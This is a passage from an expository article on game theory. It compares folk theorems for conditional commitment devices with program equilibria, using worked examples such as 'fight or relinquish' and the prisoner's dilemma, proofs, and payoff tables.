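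The table shows what player 2 can expect from different devices while player 1 keeps to the plan.

| Player 2's proposal | Player 2's number | Player 2's fallback | Result | Player 2's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even odds | drawn uniformly | fight | lottery | 5 |
| even odds | always 0.31 | fight | lottery | 5 |
| even odds | drawn uniformly | relinquish | lottery | 5 |
| player 2 wins four times in five | any | fight | both fight | 2 |
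| player 2 wins four times in five | any | relinquish | player 1 fights, player 2 relinquishes | 0 |
| none | 0 | fight | both fight | 2 |
| none | 0 | relinquish | player 1 fights, player 2 relinquishes | 0 |

Player 2 therefore loses three units by making a greedier proposal. A slightly different proposal, such as odds of 501 to 499, also leads to this loss because the rule requires an exact match. Opting out gives player 2 a payoff of 2, which is what it would get in the base game without devices. The same is true for player 1, so the plan is an equilibrium.

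The first three rows all give 5, so player 2 gains nothing by drawing the number uniformly or choosing fighting as the fallback, but the equilibrium requires both. If player 2 always submitted 0.81 and player 1 knew it, player 1 could submit 0.3 and win every time. If player 2's fallback were to relinquish, player 1 could opt out, fight, and get 10. Mixed-strategy equilibria generally give players no positive reason to randomize as required, because a player who randomizes must be indifferent between the options. Here each player has at least a defensive reason to draw uniformly, since it keeps the odds fixed whatever the other player does.

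### Why no deviation pays in any game

The argument for fight or relinquish also works for every finite two-player game. For any correlated strategy that gives each player at least their minmax value, both players propose that strategy and draw their numbers uniformly. Each also draws a fallback, independently of the number, from a minmax strategy, which is a mixed strategy that limits the other player to at most their minmax value. The proposals match and the combined number is uniform, so the players carry out exactly the correlated strategy they proposed.

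If a player keeps the proposal, changing the number doesn't affect the odds, and changing the fallback doesn't affect the outcome. The only other deviation is to change the proposal, possibly to "none". The deviating player then plays some fallback of their own against an opponent whose fallback is drawn from the minmax strategy. Their device can't depend on which action the opponent has drawn, so by definition they can expect at most their minmax value. The proposed strategy gave them at least that much, so they gain nothing. Randomizing between deviations doesn't help either, because it only averages payoffs that are no better than the original.

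It also solves the problem in the game with two fighting styles. To reach (2, 8), both players can propose (style A, relinquish) with probability 0.2 and (relinquish, style A) with probability 0.8. Each draws style A or style B as the fallback with equal probability. If the trend setter proposes anything else, the copier is equally likely to use either style, so the trend setter expects 2 from fighting in either style and 0 from relinquishing. The trend setter already expected 2, so deviating brings no gain and the equilibrium holds. It would fail if the trend setter had any information about the copier's fallback.

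In some games, punishing the other player also hurts the punisher, so the threat has to be binding, as Schelling's threats did. The device carries out the fallback automatically, and the player cannot withdraw it after seeing a different proposal.

The proof uses infinitely many devices, one for every proposal and every number, but a finite list is enough for any fixed precision.

### Why nothing lower is an equilibrium

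Theorem 1 shows that the equilibrium payoffs of the device game are exactly the feasible, individually rational payoffs. Every equilibrium payoff is feasible because, however the players draw their devices, the result is a correlated strategy.

The payoffs in any equilibrium of any voluntary device space must also be individually rational, because each player can get at least their minmax value by opting out. By private play, each of player 2's devices responds in the same way to all of player 1's neutral devices. So even if player 2 draws a device at random, player 1 faces the same mixed strategy over player 2's actions whichever neutral device they choose. Player 1 can choose the neutral device that holds the best reply to this mixed strategy, and by unconditioned play the device will carry out that reply. This gives player 1 at least their minmax value, so their equilibrium payoff must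 be at least that high, since otherwise they would gain by switching. The same argument applies to player 2.

This argument fails without private play. Suppose the copier had a device that recognized which style a neutral trend setter was about to use, and matched it. The trend setter would get 1 from either style and 0 from relinquishing. Choosing at random wouldn't help, because the device would respond to the style actually drawn. The copier could then hold the trend setter to 1 instead of 2, and use that threat to sustain payoffs such as (1, 9).

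How much the theorem adds depends on the base game. If the trend setter and the copier could not relinquish, their payoffs would always add up to 4. Each needs at least 2, so (2, 2) would be the only feasible and individually rational payoff. The players would then get the same payoffs in the device game as in the base game.

The match with the repeated-game folk theorem can fail when players have private information about their own payoffs. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) characterizes what conditional commitments can achieve in such games. The equilibrium payoffs are the feasible ones that give no player a reason to misreport their information and give each player at least what they could secure knowing only that information. This set is never empty. In contrast, *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation* (Forges and Salomon, 2014) shows that some public-good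 games have no equilibrium when the players repeat them forever and care only about their long-run average payoffs.

DiGiovanni and Clifton remove the condition on misreporting by letting devices disclose private information verifiably, and only to players who have submitted the right devices. They too prove the result in both directions. Their model gives uncommitted players the same protection as private play does.

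### What a coin toss can do without commitment

Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974 to describe what players can achieve with shared randomness alone. A mediator draws a pair of actions from a distribution both players know, and privately recommends to each player their action in the pair. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying a recommendation when the other obeys.

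In the custody dispute, the players need only a mediator who tosses a coin. If player 1 wins the toss, the mediator tells player 1 to insist and player 2 to yield. Player 2 obeys because yielding gives player 2 a payoff of 2, while insisting would give 0. Each player's expected payoff is 2.5, as with the sealed envelopes. In this game the contract helps the players draw lots fairly, but they would have kept to the result without it.

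In fight or relinquish, fighting always gives a player a higher payoff, so the losing player would not keep to the result, and no one would follow a recommendation to relinquish. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore mutual fighting, with payoffs (2, 2), while commitment devices support the whole triangle of payoffs, including (5, 5).

Kalai and colleagues trace the gap to how a player's deviation affects the other player. Once a mediator has sent the recommendations, a player who disobeys cannot change the other player's action, whereas a player who changes devices may. In the equilibrium that gives 5 each, a player who opts out to avoid a possible loss also gives up the chance that the other player will relinquish.

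A complete voluntary device space can reproduce the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium. These payoffs are feasible by definition. They are also individually rational, because a player who ignores the recommendations faces an ordinary mixed strategy and can get at least the minmax value by replying optimally.

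## Does it hold for more players and for finitely many devices?

Theorem 1 covers only two players and uses infinitely many devices. Kalai and colleagues extend it to more players and to finite lists of devices. The result loses some precision when the list is finite, and adding a third player changes how harsh a punishment can be.

### Rounding the odds

Kalai and colleagues make the set of devices finite by rounding the probabilities. In their Theorem 2, they fix a whole number *n*, allow only proposals whose probabilities are multiples of 1/*n*, and let players submit only the numbers 1/*n*, 2/*n*, …, 1. The resulting device space is finite and voluntary, and it supports every individually rational correlated strategy whose probabilities are multiples of 1/*n*.

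The proof barely changes, because a uniform draw by one player still fixes the odds whatever number the other submits. The sum of the two numbers is almost never whole in the infinite version, but when it is whole here, it must count as 1 rather than 0, because 0 would select the first action pair even if the proposal gave that pair no probability. The fallbacks need no rounding, since a player draws the fallback before submitting the device and can use any odds.

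In fight or relinquish, *n* = 2 is enough for (5, 5). Of the ten possible proposals, four name a single action pair and six give even odds to two pairs. Each proposal can be combined with either of two numbers and either of two fallbacks, so each player has 40 committed devices, plus two neutral ones. Suppose both players propose even odds between (fight, relinquish) and (relinquish, fight), choose fighting as the fallback, and toss a coin to choose between the numbers ½ and 1. The payoffs are then as follows.

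| | player 2 submits ½ | player 2 submits 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **player 1 submits ½** | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |
| **player 1 submits 1** | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |

Either number gives a player an expected payoff of 5, and any other proposal leads to a fight and a payoff of at most 2.

The only other individually rational payoff with *n* = 2 is (2, 2). With *n* = 5, the players can also reach (2, 8), (4, 6), (6, 4) and (8, 2), but they can no longer reach (5, 5), which needs even odds. With *n* = 1,000, neighbouring points on the sloping side of the triangle are 0.01 apart, so every target on that side is within 0.005 of a point the players can reach.

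At *n* = 100, fight or relinquish has 176,851 proposals, and each player has more than 35 million devices. A contract doesn't have to list them all, because it only needs a rule for computing the response to any pair of devices. Kalai and colleagues show that this computation takes time polynomial in log *n*, which is roughly the number of digits in *n*.

### Why a finite list leaves gaps

A short list of devices can't produce every lottery, even though players can draw their devices with any odds. In the fight or relinquish example with two labels, the other player can exploit anyone who favours one label, as with the sealed envelopes. Only even draws are stable, so the two labels give (5, 5) and no other point on the sloping side. Other points need different devices. For (2, 8), each player could have five labels, with player 1 winning only when the labels match.

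Theorem 3 generalizes this to two-player games with rational payoffs. In such a game, some finite voluntary device space supports every feasible, individually rational payoff if and only if those payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes.

Kalai and colleagues sketch the proof. If one side of the region slants, it must be part of the edge of the feasible set, because the minmax values cut that set only along vertical and horizontal lines. All feasible payoffs lie on one side of this edge, so an average of outcomes can fall on the edge only if every outcome in the average does. If we take an equilibrium with a payoff on the slanted side and delete every device the players never use in it, every remaining pair of devices gives a payoff on the same line.

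If the line slopes downward, one player's gain is always a proportional loss for the other. The remaining game is then zero-sum after a change of units, and each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of a finite zero-sum game.

If the line slopes upward, the players gain and lose together, and such a coordination game can have several equilibrium payoffs. Only one is possible here, because each player uses all of their remaining devices in the equilibrium we started from and so must be indifferent between them. Both players stay indifferent if we reverse the sign of player 2's payoffs. The same draws are therefore also an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, which again has only one equilibrium payoff.

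Each selection of devices therefore contributes at most one point to the slanted side. If each player has four devices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 ways to select at least one for each player, so equilibria can reach at most 225 of the side's infinitely many points.

Neither base game passes the test. Fight or relinquish has a slanted side from (2, 8) to (8, 2), and the prisoner's dilemma has two slanted sides that meet at (3, 3). Mutual cooperation needs no lottery, and the flexible lawyers reach it with four devices each. But players with finitely many devices cannot reach every point on the two slanted sides.

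In one game that does pass, each player decides only whether the other gets 1 or 0. The feasible payoffs fill a square, and both minmax values are 0. Neither player can affect their own payoff, so every pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium, and the neutral devices alone achieve every payoff pair in the square. For other rectangles, the proof builds devices that give each player the same kind of control over the other's payoff. It needs rational payoffs only for this step, where a finite number of devices must reproduce certain probabilities exactly.

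Few games are like this, so an exact theorem generally needs infinitely many devices. Using finitely many loses little in practice, and Kalai and colleagues consider the rounded version sufficient for many purposes.

### Finding the dissenter

With two players, each device punishes the other player if the proposals differ, without needing to identify who broke the agreement. With three players, the punishers have to identify whom to punish.

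A game in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows why this matters. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 from one of the other two and give it to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, each player gets 6. If player 2 defects, player 3 can retaliate by defecting too, and player 1 can take 3 from player 2, which leaves player 2 with 5. But if player 1 takes the 3 from player 3 by mistake, player 2 gets 11.

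Players who judge each other by their actions risk making such mistakes, because defecting as a punishment looks the same as defecting first. Cooper and colleagues find that an earlier kind of program, which simulates only one of the other players at a time, fails for this reason. Devices can avoid the problem by comparing proposals instead of actions, since a player who punishes has still submitted the agreed proposal.

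Kalai and colleagues remark briefly that the same technique works for more than two players if the punishers jointly control the action used, and so correlate their punishment. They don't spell out the response rule, but the two-player rule is not hard to extend to three players. Each proposal now includes a lottery over all three players' actions and, for each player, a lottery over the other two players' actions, to be used if that player dissents. The rule has three cases.

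- If all three proposals match, the players carry out the main lottery, using the fractional part of the sum of their three numbers.
- If exactly two match, the third player is the dissenter. The two who agree carry out their lottery against the dissenter, using the fractional part of the sum of their own two numbers, and the dissenter plays their own fallback.
- In every other case, all three play their fallbacks.

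A player who submits "none" counts as a dissenter, and the other two respond in the same way whatever action that player's neutral device holds, so the space is still voluntary. In larger groups, the dissenter is the one player whose proposal differs when all the others make the same proposal.

### Punishing together

Players can punish more harshly when they correlate their actions than when they randomize separately. The following three-player game illustrates this. It is not from Kalai and colleagues, and the arithmetic is worked out here. Players 1 and 2 each choose H or T, and player 3 chooses A or B. The table gives player 3's payoffs.

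| Players 1 and 2 | player 3 chooses A | player 3 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **H, H** | 0 | 1 |
| **H, T** | 1 | 1 |
| **T, H** | 1 | 1 |
| **T, T** | 1 | 0 |

Suppose players 1 and 2 randomize independently, choosing H with probabilities *p* and *q*. Player 3 gets 1 − *pq* from A and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) from B. To keep player 3's payoff low, players 1 and 2 need both *pq* and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) to be large. But the product of these two numbers is *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than 1/16, so the smaller of them is never more than ¼. Player 3 can therefore always get at least ¾. Players 1 and 2 can hold player 3 to exactly ¾ by each tossing a fair coin.

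If the punishers share one coin instead, and play (H, H) on heads and (T, T) on tails, player 3 gets ½ from either action. They can't push player 3's payoff any lower, because player 3 can choose between A and B by tossing a coin and get at least ½ on average against every pair of actions. So player 3's minmax value is ¾ against independent punishers and ½ against correlated ones.

The devices need no public coin for this. Suppose player 3 dissents, and players 1 and 2 have drawn 0.62 and 0.55. The fractional part of their sum, 1.17, is 0.17. This selects (H, H), as does any result up to 0.5. Player 3 then gets 0 with fallback A and 1 with fallback B.

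Player 3's device must not be able to react to this result. If it could, it would choose B against (H, H) and A against (T, T), and player 3 would always get 1. But the punishers' devices must react to each other's numbers to coordinate. The response rule therefore lets a device use other players' numbers only if it carries the same proposal as theirs. Reacting to player 1's number but not player 2's would not help player 3, because the fractional part of the sum would still be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

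Correlated punishment adds the feasible payoffs that give player 3 at least ½ but less than ¾, as long as the other two players also get at least their own minmax values. For example, suppose players 1 and 2 each get 1 when player 3 gets 0, and 0 otherwise. The feasible payoffs are then (*t*, *t*, 1 − *t*) for any *t* from 0 to 1. The others can hold player 1 or player 2 to 0, so only player 3's minmax value restricts *t*. Independent punishment supports values of *t* up to ¼ and correlated punishment supports values up to ½, which doubles the most that players 1 and 2 can each get in equilibrium.

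With three or more players, the option to stay neutral rules out payoffs below the correlated minmax value, so "individually rational" has to refer to correlated punishment. Cooper and colleagues use independent punishment when they restate Moshe Tennenholtz's theorem about program games for any number of players, so the two theorems allow different payoffs.

The gap can widen with more punishers. In *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) study teams that play against a single opponent. In one family of games, the team gets 1 if all *n* players, including the opponent, choose the same one of *m* actions, and 0 otherwise. A correlated team can secure 1/*m*, while an independent team can secure only 1/*m*ⁿ⁻¹, a ratio of *m*ⁿ⁻². Basilico and colleagues prove that no game with *n* players and *m* actions each has a larger ratio. The game above is the case with three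 players and two actions. With four punishers and two actions, the team can secure ½ if it correlates and 1/16 if it does not.

Correlated punishments are also easier to compute. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) points out that a correlated team acts like a single player, which reduces the problem to a two-player zero-sum game that linear programming can solve. For independent punishers, *Approximability and parameterized complexity of minmax values* (2008) proves that even approximating the minmax value of a three-player game is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method.

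Punishers who randomize independently may also need irrational probabilities. In another example from Basilico and colleagues, the team gets 1 if both members and the opponent choose their first action, 2 if all three choose their second, and 0 otherwise. If the members randomize independently, they do best when each chooses the first action with probability 2 − √2, which guarantees an expected payoff of about 0.34. If they correlate, they can both choose the first action with probability ⅔ and both choose the second otherwise, which guarantees ⅔. A finite device space with *n* = 3 can implement that lottery exactly.

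Punishers in a repeated game have to do more to hide their plans, because the deviator sees every move. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) solves this with encryption. After a deviation, the punishers use their moves in the game to exchange a secret random number, from which they generate all later punishments. This works only if the deviator lacks the computing power to break the code. With devices, the response rule keeps the plans hidden regardless of the dissenter's computing power.

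The rule for finding a dissenter can fail when two players deviate together, and Nash equilibrium only requires that no player gain by deviating alone. Suppose the agreed payoffs in the three-player game are (0, 0, 1). Neither player 1 nor player 2 gains by dissenting alone, but if both switch to the same new proposal, player 3 looks like the dissenter. Their devices then punish player 3, who kept to the agreement, and all three players get ½. An equilibrium that also withstands such joint deviations is called a strong equilibrium, and Kalai and colleagues note that Monderer and Tennenholtz studied these in 2006 for a similar kind of device.

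## How do program games reach the same kind of result?

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), six years before Kalai and colleagues published their theorem. In a program game, the players' programs can read one another's text. In both proofs, the players agree on an outcome, and anyone who submits something else is punished.

In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers share a computer, and each decides whether to let the public use some of their disk space. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which allowing public use means cooperating. The obvious programs are one that always allows public use and one that always refuses. Programs can do more because they have a double role, which John von Neumann described in a 1945 report on an early computer. A program is both a set of instructions for the computer to carry out and a file that it or another program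 can read and compare with other files.

A program outputs a mixed strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the instruction DO(*x*, *y*) means "cooperate with probability *x* and defect with probability *y*". The computer draws each player's action separately, so a program, unlike a commitment device, can randomize after the player submits it. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

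### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz has both players in the prisoner's dilemma submit this program:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0);
ELSE DO(0, 1);
STOP;
```

P1 and P2 stand for the texts of the two players' programs. The program cooperates if the texts are identical and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both cooperate and get 3. If player 1 submits anything else, the texts differ, and player 2's program defects whatever player 1's new program does. Player 1 then gets 1 by defecting, 0 by cooperating, and something in between by mixing. Every deviation lowers player 1's payoff by at least 2, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium.

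Like a commitment device, the program responds to what the other player submits, not to their action, so the outcome is never ambiguous. Tennenholtz presents program equilibrium as a way to give a definite meaning to statements like "I will cooperate if you will cooperate". The drawback is that one extra space in either program's text makes both programs defect.

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) calls the exact-copy program CliqueBot and points out that no opponent can exploit it. CliqueBot cooperates only with its own copy, which also cooperates, so its player never gets 0.

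Mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If both players submit DO(0, 1), neither can gain by switching, because the other's program defects regardless. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states the general rule that if a combination of fixed actions is an equilibrium of the base game, the programs that always play those actions form a program equilibrium.

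### Programs that always finish

A program that runs forever never chooses an action, which leaves the players without payoffs. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (J. V. Howard, 1988) explains how this can easily happen. A natural plan is to simulate the other program and choose the best reply to its action, but if both programs do this, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. J. V. Howard (not the Nigel Howard who developed the theory of metagames) solves this by imposing a time limit.

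Tennenholtz avoids the problem by restricting the programming language. His programs can store a mixed strategy in a variable, make comparisons, choose between branches with IF, THEN and ELSE, and call for an action with DO. No instruction sends the computer back to an earlier line or makes it run another program, so the computer runs each line at most once. Every comparison ends because the texts are finite. Tennenholtz adds that other languages would also work, as long as every program reaches a DO instruction whatever programs the other players submit.

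A program that finishes can still be faulty, for example if one of its branches doesn't lead to an action. Tennenholtz treats all faulty programs as a single program called "false" and sets the payoffs so that a player who submits it gets less than in any outcome of the base game, while the other players get more than in any outcome. No player can gain by switching to a faulty program, so these programs don't affect the results.

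### A table of punishments

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players have the same agreed action and the same punishment, but in other games these may differ between players. If there are more than two players, the programs must also determine whom to punish. Tennenholtz solves both problems by having every player submit the same text.

The program's text begins with a table of mixed strategies. The entry X(*i*, *j*) is the strategy player *j* uses to punish player *i*, and the diagonal entry X(*i*, *i*) is player *i*'s part in the agreed outcome. The program then compares every other player's text with its own. If player *i*'s text is different, the program plays its part in punishing player *i* and stops. If all the texts match, it plays its part in the agreed outcome. Identical texts can produce different actions because MY INDEX stands for the number of the player who submitted the program.

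The three-player game used earlier to compare punishments shows how this works. If the actions are (H, H, A) or (T, T, B), players 1 and 2 each get 1 and player 3 gets 0. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 get 0 and player 3 gets 1. Suppose the players agree that players 1 and 2 will play H, while player 3 will play A with probability ¼ and B with probability ¾. The expected payoffs are then ¼ each for players 1 and 2 and ¾ for player 3. The program's table could look like this, with the agreed strategies in italics on the diagonal.

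| | player 1 plays | player 2 plays | player 3 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **player 1's text differs** | *H* | H | B |
| **player 2's text differs** | H | *H* | B |
| **player 3's text differs** | H or T, ½ each | H or T, ½ each | *A with probability ¼, B with probability ¾* |

Player 3 would rather play B every time and get 1, but can do so only by submitting a different text. The texts of players 1 and 2 then match each other but not player 3's, so their programs each toss a separate coin to choose between H and T. Player 3 now expects ¾ from either action, which is no improvement. If player 1 deviates instead, player 2 plays H and player 3 plays B. Player 3 then gets 1 and player 1 gets 0, whatever player 1 does. The same is true if player 2 deviates, so the three programs are an equilibrium.

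Like the devices that compare proposals, these programs never treat a punisher as the player who broke the agreement. If two players deviate, the remaining programs punish the lower-numbered one, because they check the texts in order and stop at the first mismatch. This choice is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect whether the programs are a Nash equilibrium.

### What the theorem covers

Tennenholtz's Theorem 2 applies to games with any finite number of players and actions. It has two parts:

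- Every individually rational combination of mixed strategies is what the players play in some program equilibrium.
- The payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible, individually rational payoffs.

"Feasible" has a narrower meaning here than in the theorem of Kalai and colleagues. It includes only payoffs that players can produce with independent mixed strategies. In a footnote, Tennenholtz says he uses no "convex hull" of programs, meaning he doesn't include weighted averages of the programs' payoffs. He leaves mixtures of programs for further study.

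In the fight or relinquish game, for example, both players can submit a program that fights with probability 5/8 if the two programs' texts match and always fights otherwise. Each player then has an expected payoff of 3.125, the most they can get when both fight with the same probability and randomize independently. A player who deviates gets at most 2. The theorem does not cover the payoffs (5, 5), which players can reach with conditional commitment devices.

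Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so some mixed strategies are only approximate. With *k* binary digits, the error is at most about 2⁻ᵏ. A probability of 5/8 is exactly 0.101 in binary, but no finite number of binary digits gives exactly ⅓.

The program with the table proves the first part of the theorem. As with commitment devices, a player who deviates faces minmax strategies and so gains nothing.

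The second part also requires that no equilibrium gives a player less than their minmax value. Tennenholtz doesn't spell out this step, but it follows from the limits of his language. A program can check whether two players' texts are identical, but it can't examine what a text contains. The other players' programs therefore respond in the same way to any text that differs from all of theirs. A player can write a program that always plays one fixed action, adding a redundant line if needed to make the text unique. The other programs will play the same mixed strategies whichever action the player picks, so the player can pick the best reply to those strategies. This gives the player at least their minmax value, just as private play does for a player with neutral devices.

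### How a program can recognize itself

In Tennenholtz's language, a program can refer to its own text as MY PROGRAM. In earlier versions of the program game, a program received only its opponent's text. It couldn't just contain a copy of itself to compare with that text, because its other instructions would make it longer than the copy.

The solution is to store only part of the text and use it twice. The following program, written in English, does this:

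> Cooperate if the other program is the following phrase and then the same phrase in quotation marks, and otherwise defect: "Cooperate if the other program is the following phrase and then the same phrase in quotation marks, and otherwise defect:"

The phrase in quotation marks repeats everything that comes before it. Writing the phrase out and then again in quotation marks gives the whole program. The program therefore cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other text, without receiving its own text as an input. Programmers call this technique quining.

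J. V. Howard wrote a similar algorithm in English and then turned it into a 37-line BASIC program. The first 18 lines are instructions, the next 18 repeat those instructions as data, and the last marks the end. The program goes through its data twice, first to check the other program's instructions and then the other program's data.

A result in computability theory, Kleene's second recursion theorem, shows that self-recognition doesn't depend on any particular language. Nakayama (2000), in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, applies it to players who are programs numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each program receives its opponent's number but not its own. Let φₑ(*x*) be the output of program *e* when its opponent is program *x*. The theorem says that for any computable function *f* of two numbers, there is a program *e* such that

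φₑ(*x*) = *f*(*e*, *x*) for every *x*.

Program *e*'s output can therefore depend on its own number. To get an exact-copy program, we let *f*(*e*, *x*) be "cooperate" if *x* = *e* and "defect" otherwise. A computer can calculate this function by comparing two numbers, so the theorem guarantees that a program with this behaviour exists. There are infinitely many such programs, and any two with different numbers defect against each other.

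### Program games before 2004

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the exact-copy program to Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. McAfee's paper was unpublished, and Howard learned of it only when his own paper was about to go to press. According to LaVictoire and colleagues, McAfee wrote his program as a formula in recursion theory. It would have defected against Howard's BASIC program, even though both implemented the same idea.

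Anatol Rapoport argued in 1966 that two fully rational players in the same situation must reach the same decision, so each should cooperate, because mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. To clarify this argument, Howard replaced the rational players with programs that can check whether they are alike. He credited the underlying idea to Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers, the numbers that encode their programs, written on their foreheads. LaVictoire and colleagues note that Binmore himself considered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational.

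Howard imagined a tournament with five programs that always defect and five copies of his self-recognizing program. Each program plays every other once, and the payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. A program that always defects scores 9, one point from each of its nine games. A self-recognizing program scores 13, with 2 points from each of the four other copies and 1 from each of the five defectors. Howard also observed that two different programs could recognize each other without recognizing themselves, so this kind of cooperation doesn't require identical texts.

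In 1998, Ariel Rubinstein analysed the choice of program as a game in its own right. His players choose Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of computers, and a machine that never halts or gives an invalid answer plays a default action fixed in advance. He also gave a folk theorem for two players and single pairs of actions. A pair is an equilibrium outcome if each player has one fixed action that limits the other's payoff to no more than the pair gives them, which is the easy case where a single committed lawyer is enough.

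Tennenholtz's reference list includes none of these three works. His theorem goes further than Rubinstein's because it allows any number of players, and mixed strategies in both the agreement and the punishment. In the game with two fighting styles, Rubinstein's condition rules out every pair of actions. A player can get 3 against either fixed style and 10 against an opponent who relinquishes, so each player would need at least 3 from the agreed pair, and no pair gives both of them that much. With Tennenholtz's program, both players can fight with probability 5/8, choosing between the styles at random, and expect 3.125 each. If either deviates, the other's program always fights and still chooses the style at random, which limits the deviator to an expected payoff of 2.

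## How do devices differ from programs, and does it change the payoffs?

In fight or relinquish, both players can get 5 with commitment devices, but equal payoffs with Tennenholtz's programs can be at most 3.125 each, even though Kalai and colleagues write that such programs may be viewed as commitment devices. The gap arises because the players may randomize different things in the two settings, and it closes if they may also choose their programs at random. The lowest equilibrium payoffs can differ too, because some programs allow harsher punishment of a deviating player than any voluntary device space does.

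### Programs as devices

A program game is a device game if every program halts and outputs an action against every opposing program. Each player's devices are the programs they may submit. To find R(p₁, p₂), we run each program with the other's text as input and record the two actions. Every pair of programs then has exactly one outcome, which is all the definition of a device space requires.

Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma may submit the exact-copy program, a program that always cooperates, or one that always defects. Running all nine pairs produces the divorce table with the tough lawyer removed. The exact-copy program corresponds to the flexible lawyer, and the other two programs correspond to the neutral devices.

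If two programs simulate each other forever, R has no value for that pair, and Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined. Their program games are therefore device games only if someone restricts the programs or, as Rubinstein did, sets a default action for programs that never halt.

Tennenholtz's programs always halt, but they output mixed strategies, whereas R has to return single actions. A program that randomizes after submission binds its player to the odds. If each player instead drew a random number before submitting, and the program and number together counted as a device, the game would change because players could choose their numbers. Suppose both players submit the program that fights with probability 5/8 against an identical text, and the number decides whether it fights. Player 1 can then pick a number that always leads to fighting, which raises that player's expected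 payoff from 3.125 to (5/8) × 2 + (3/8) × 10 = 5.

A jointly controlled lottery solves this. Each device contains a program and two numbers. The fractional part of the sum of the players' first numbers determines player 1's action, and the fractional part of the sum of their second numbers determines player 2's. If both players draw their numbers uniformly and independently, neither can bias either action, and the actions stay independent of each other. Every program equilibrium then becomes an equilibrium of the device game with the same payoffs. Letting R return mixed strategies is simpler.

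With two players, Tennenholtz's game even satisfies private play, because his programs can't examine the contents of each other's text. In a richer language, a program could search its opponent's text for the name of the action the opponent will play.

### Three models side by side

Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) allows such a language. Players may submit any Turing machine, so a program can both read the other program's text and run it. The programs can't randomize, but players may choose them at random. To deal with endless simulation, Fortnow reduces a player's payoff with every step their program takes. He published a version of this working paper in conference proceedings in 2009.

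The table compares the three models for two players. In a pure equilibrium, each player submits a particular device or program, while in a mixed equilibrium each may choose one at random.

| | Kalai and colleagues | Tennenholtz | Fortnow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What players submit** | a device from a given set | a program without loops | any program |
| **Output** | one action | a mixed strategy | one action, or nothing |
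| **When randomization happens** | before submission | after the programs have run | before submission |
| **Equilibria considered** | pure and mixed | pure | pure and mixed |
| **What guarantees an outcome** | the response rule covers every pair | every program halts | programs that never halt also have payoffs |
| **What the other side can read** | whatever the response rule lets it react to | whether the two texts are identical | the whole text, and the action it produces |
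| **Opting out** | a neutral device, whose action stays private | a fixed-action program, whose action stays private | a fixed-action program, whose action the other program can discover |

### The highest payoffs

Kalai and colleagues compare their result with Tennenholtz's in the game with two fighting styles. Suppose each player relinquishes with probability *q* and otherwise tosses a coin to choose a style. Both fight with probability (1 − *q*)², and each then expects 2. A player gets 10 by fighting while the other relinquishes, which happens with probability *q*(1 − *q*), and gets 0 by relinquishing. Each player's expected payoff is therefore

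2(1 − *q*)² + 10*q*(1 − *q*) = 2 + 6*q* − 8*q*².

This is highest at *q* = 3/8, where it equals 2 + 2.25 − 1.125 = 3.125. Devices can give each player 5.

Kalai and colleagues call 3.125 the largest symmetric payoff that program equilibria can reach here, but that is exact only if both players relinquish equally often. If the trend setter uses style A with probability 0.59, the copier uses style B with probability 0.67, and both otherwise relinquish, the trend setter expects about 3.133 and the copier about 3.142. The best equal payoff is about 3.137, only slightly more than 3.125. In fight or relinquish, 3.125 is exact, because the players get equal payoffs only if they fight equally often.

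The gap is wider when one player gets more than the other. In the fight or relinquish game, if player 1 fights with probability *a* and player 2 with probability *b*, their payoffs are 10*a* − 8*ab* and 10*b* − 8*ab*. If player 2 must get at least 2, the most player 1 can get is 4.5, with *a* = 3/4 and *b* = 1/2. With devices, player 1 can get 8.

Independent draws can't reach any point on the sloping side from (2, 8) to (8, 2). Payoffs there add up to 10, so exactly one player must relinquish every time. Independent draws ensure this only if one player always fights and the other always relinquishes, but then the player who relinquishes gets 0 and would do better to opt out.

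Programs reach fewer payoffs than devices, even though programs can output mixed strategies and devices can't. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to Tennenholtz considering only pure equilibria, while they let players draw their devices at random. They see advantages in both approaches. A program that outputs a mixed strategy makes it easier to punish unpredictably, because it leaves the choice of how to punish until later. Drawing the device beforehand is necessary for their full folk theorem, and it may also be easier in practice, since a player can randomize in their head instead of building a device that randomizes.

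Fortnow remarks that Tennenholtz's model gives a similar result if it allows mixed strategies and borrows the technique of Kalai and colleagues. He doesn't work this out, but his own programs show the method. Each player writes a random string of bits into their program. If the rest of both programs matches the agreed text, each program reads the other's string and combines it with its own, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ, so 101 and 100 give 001. Both programs then look up the result in the same table of action pairs.

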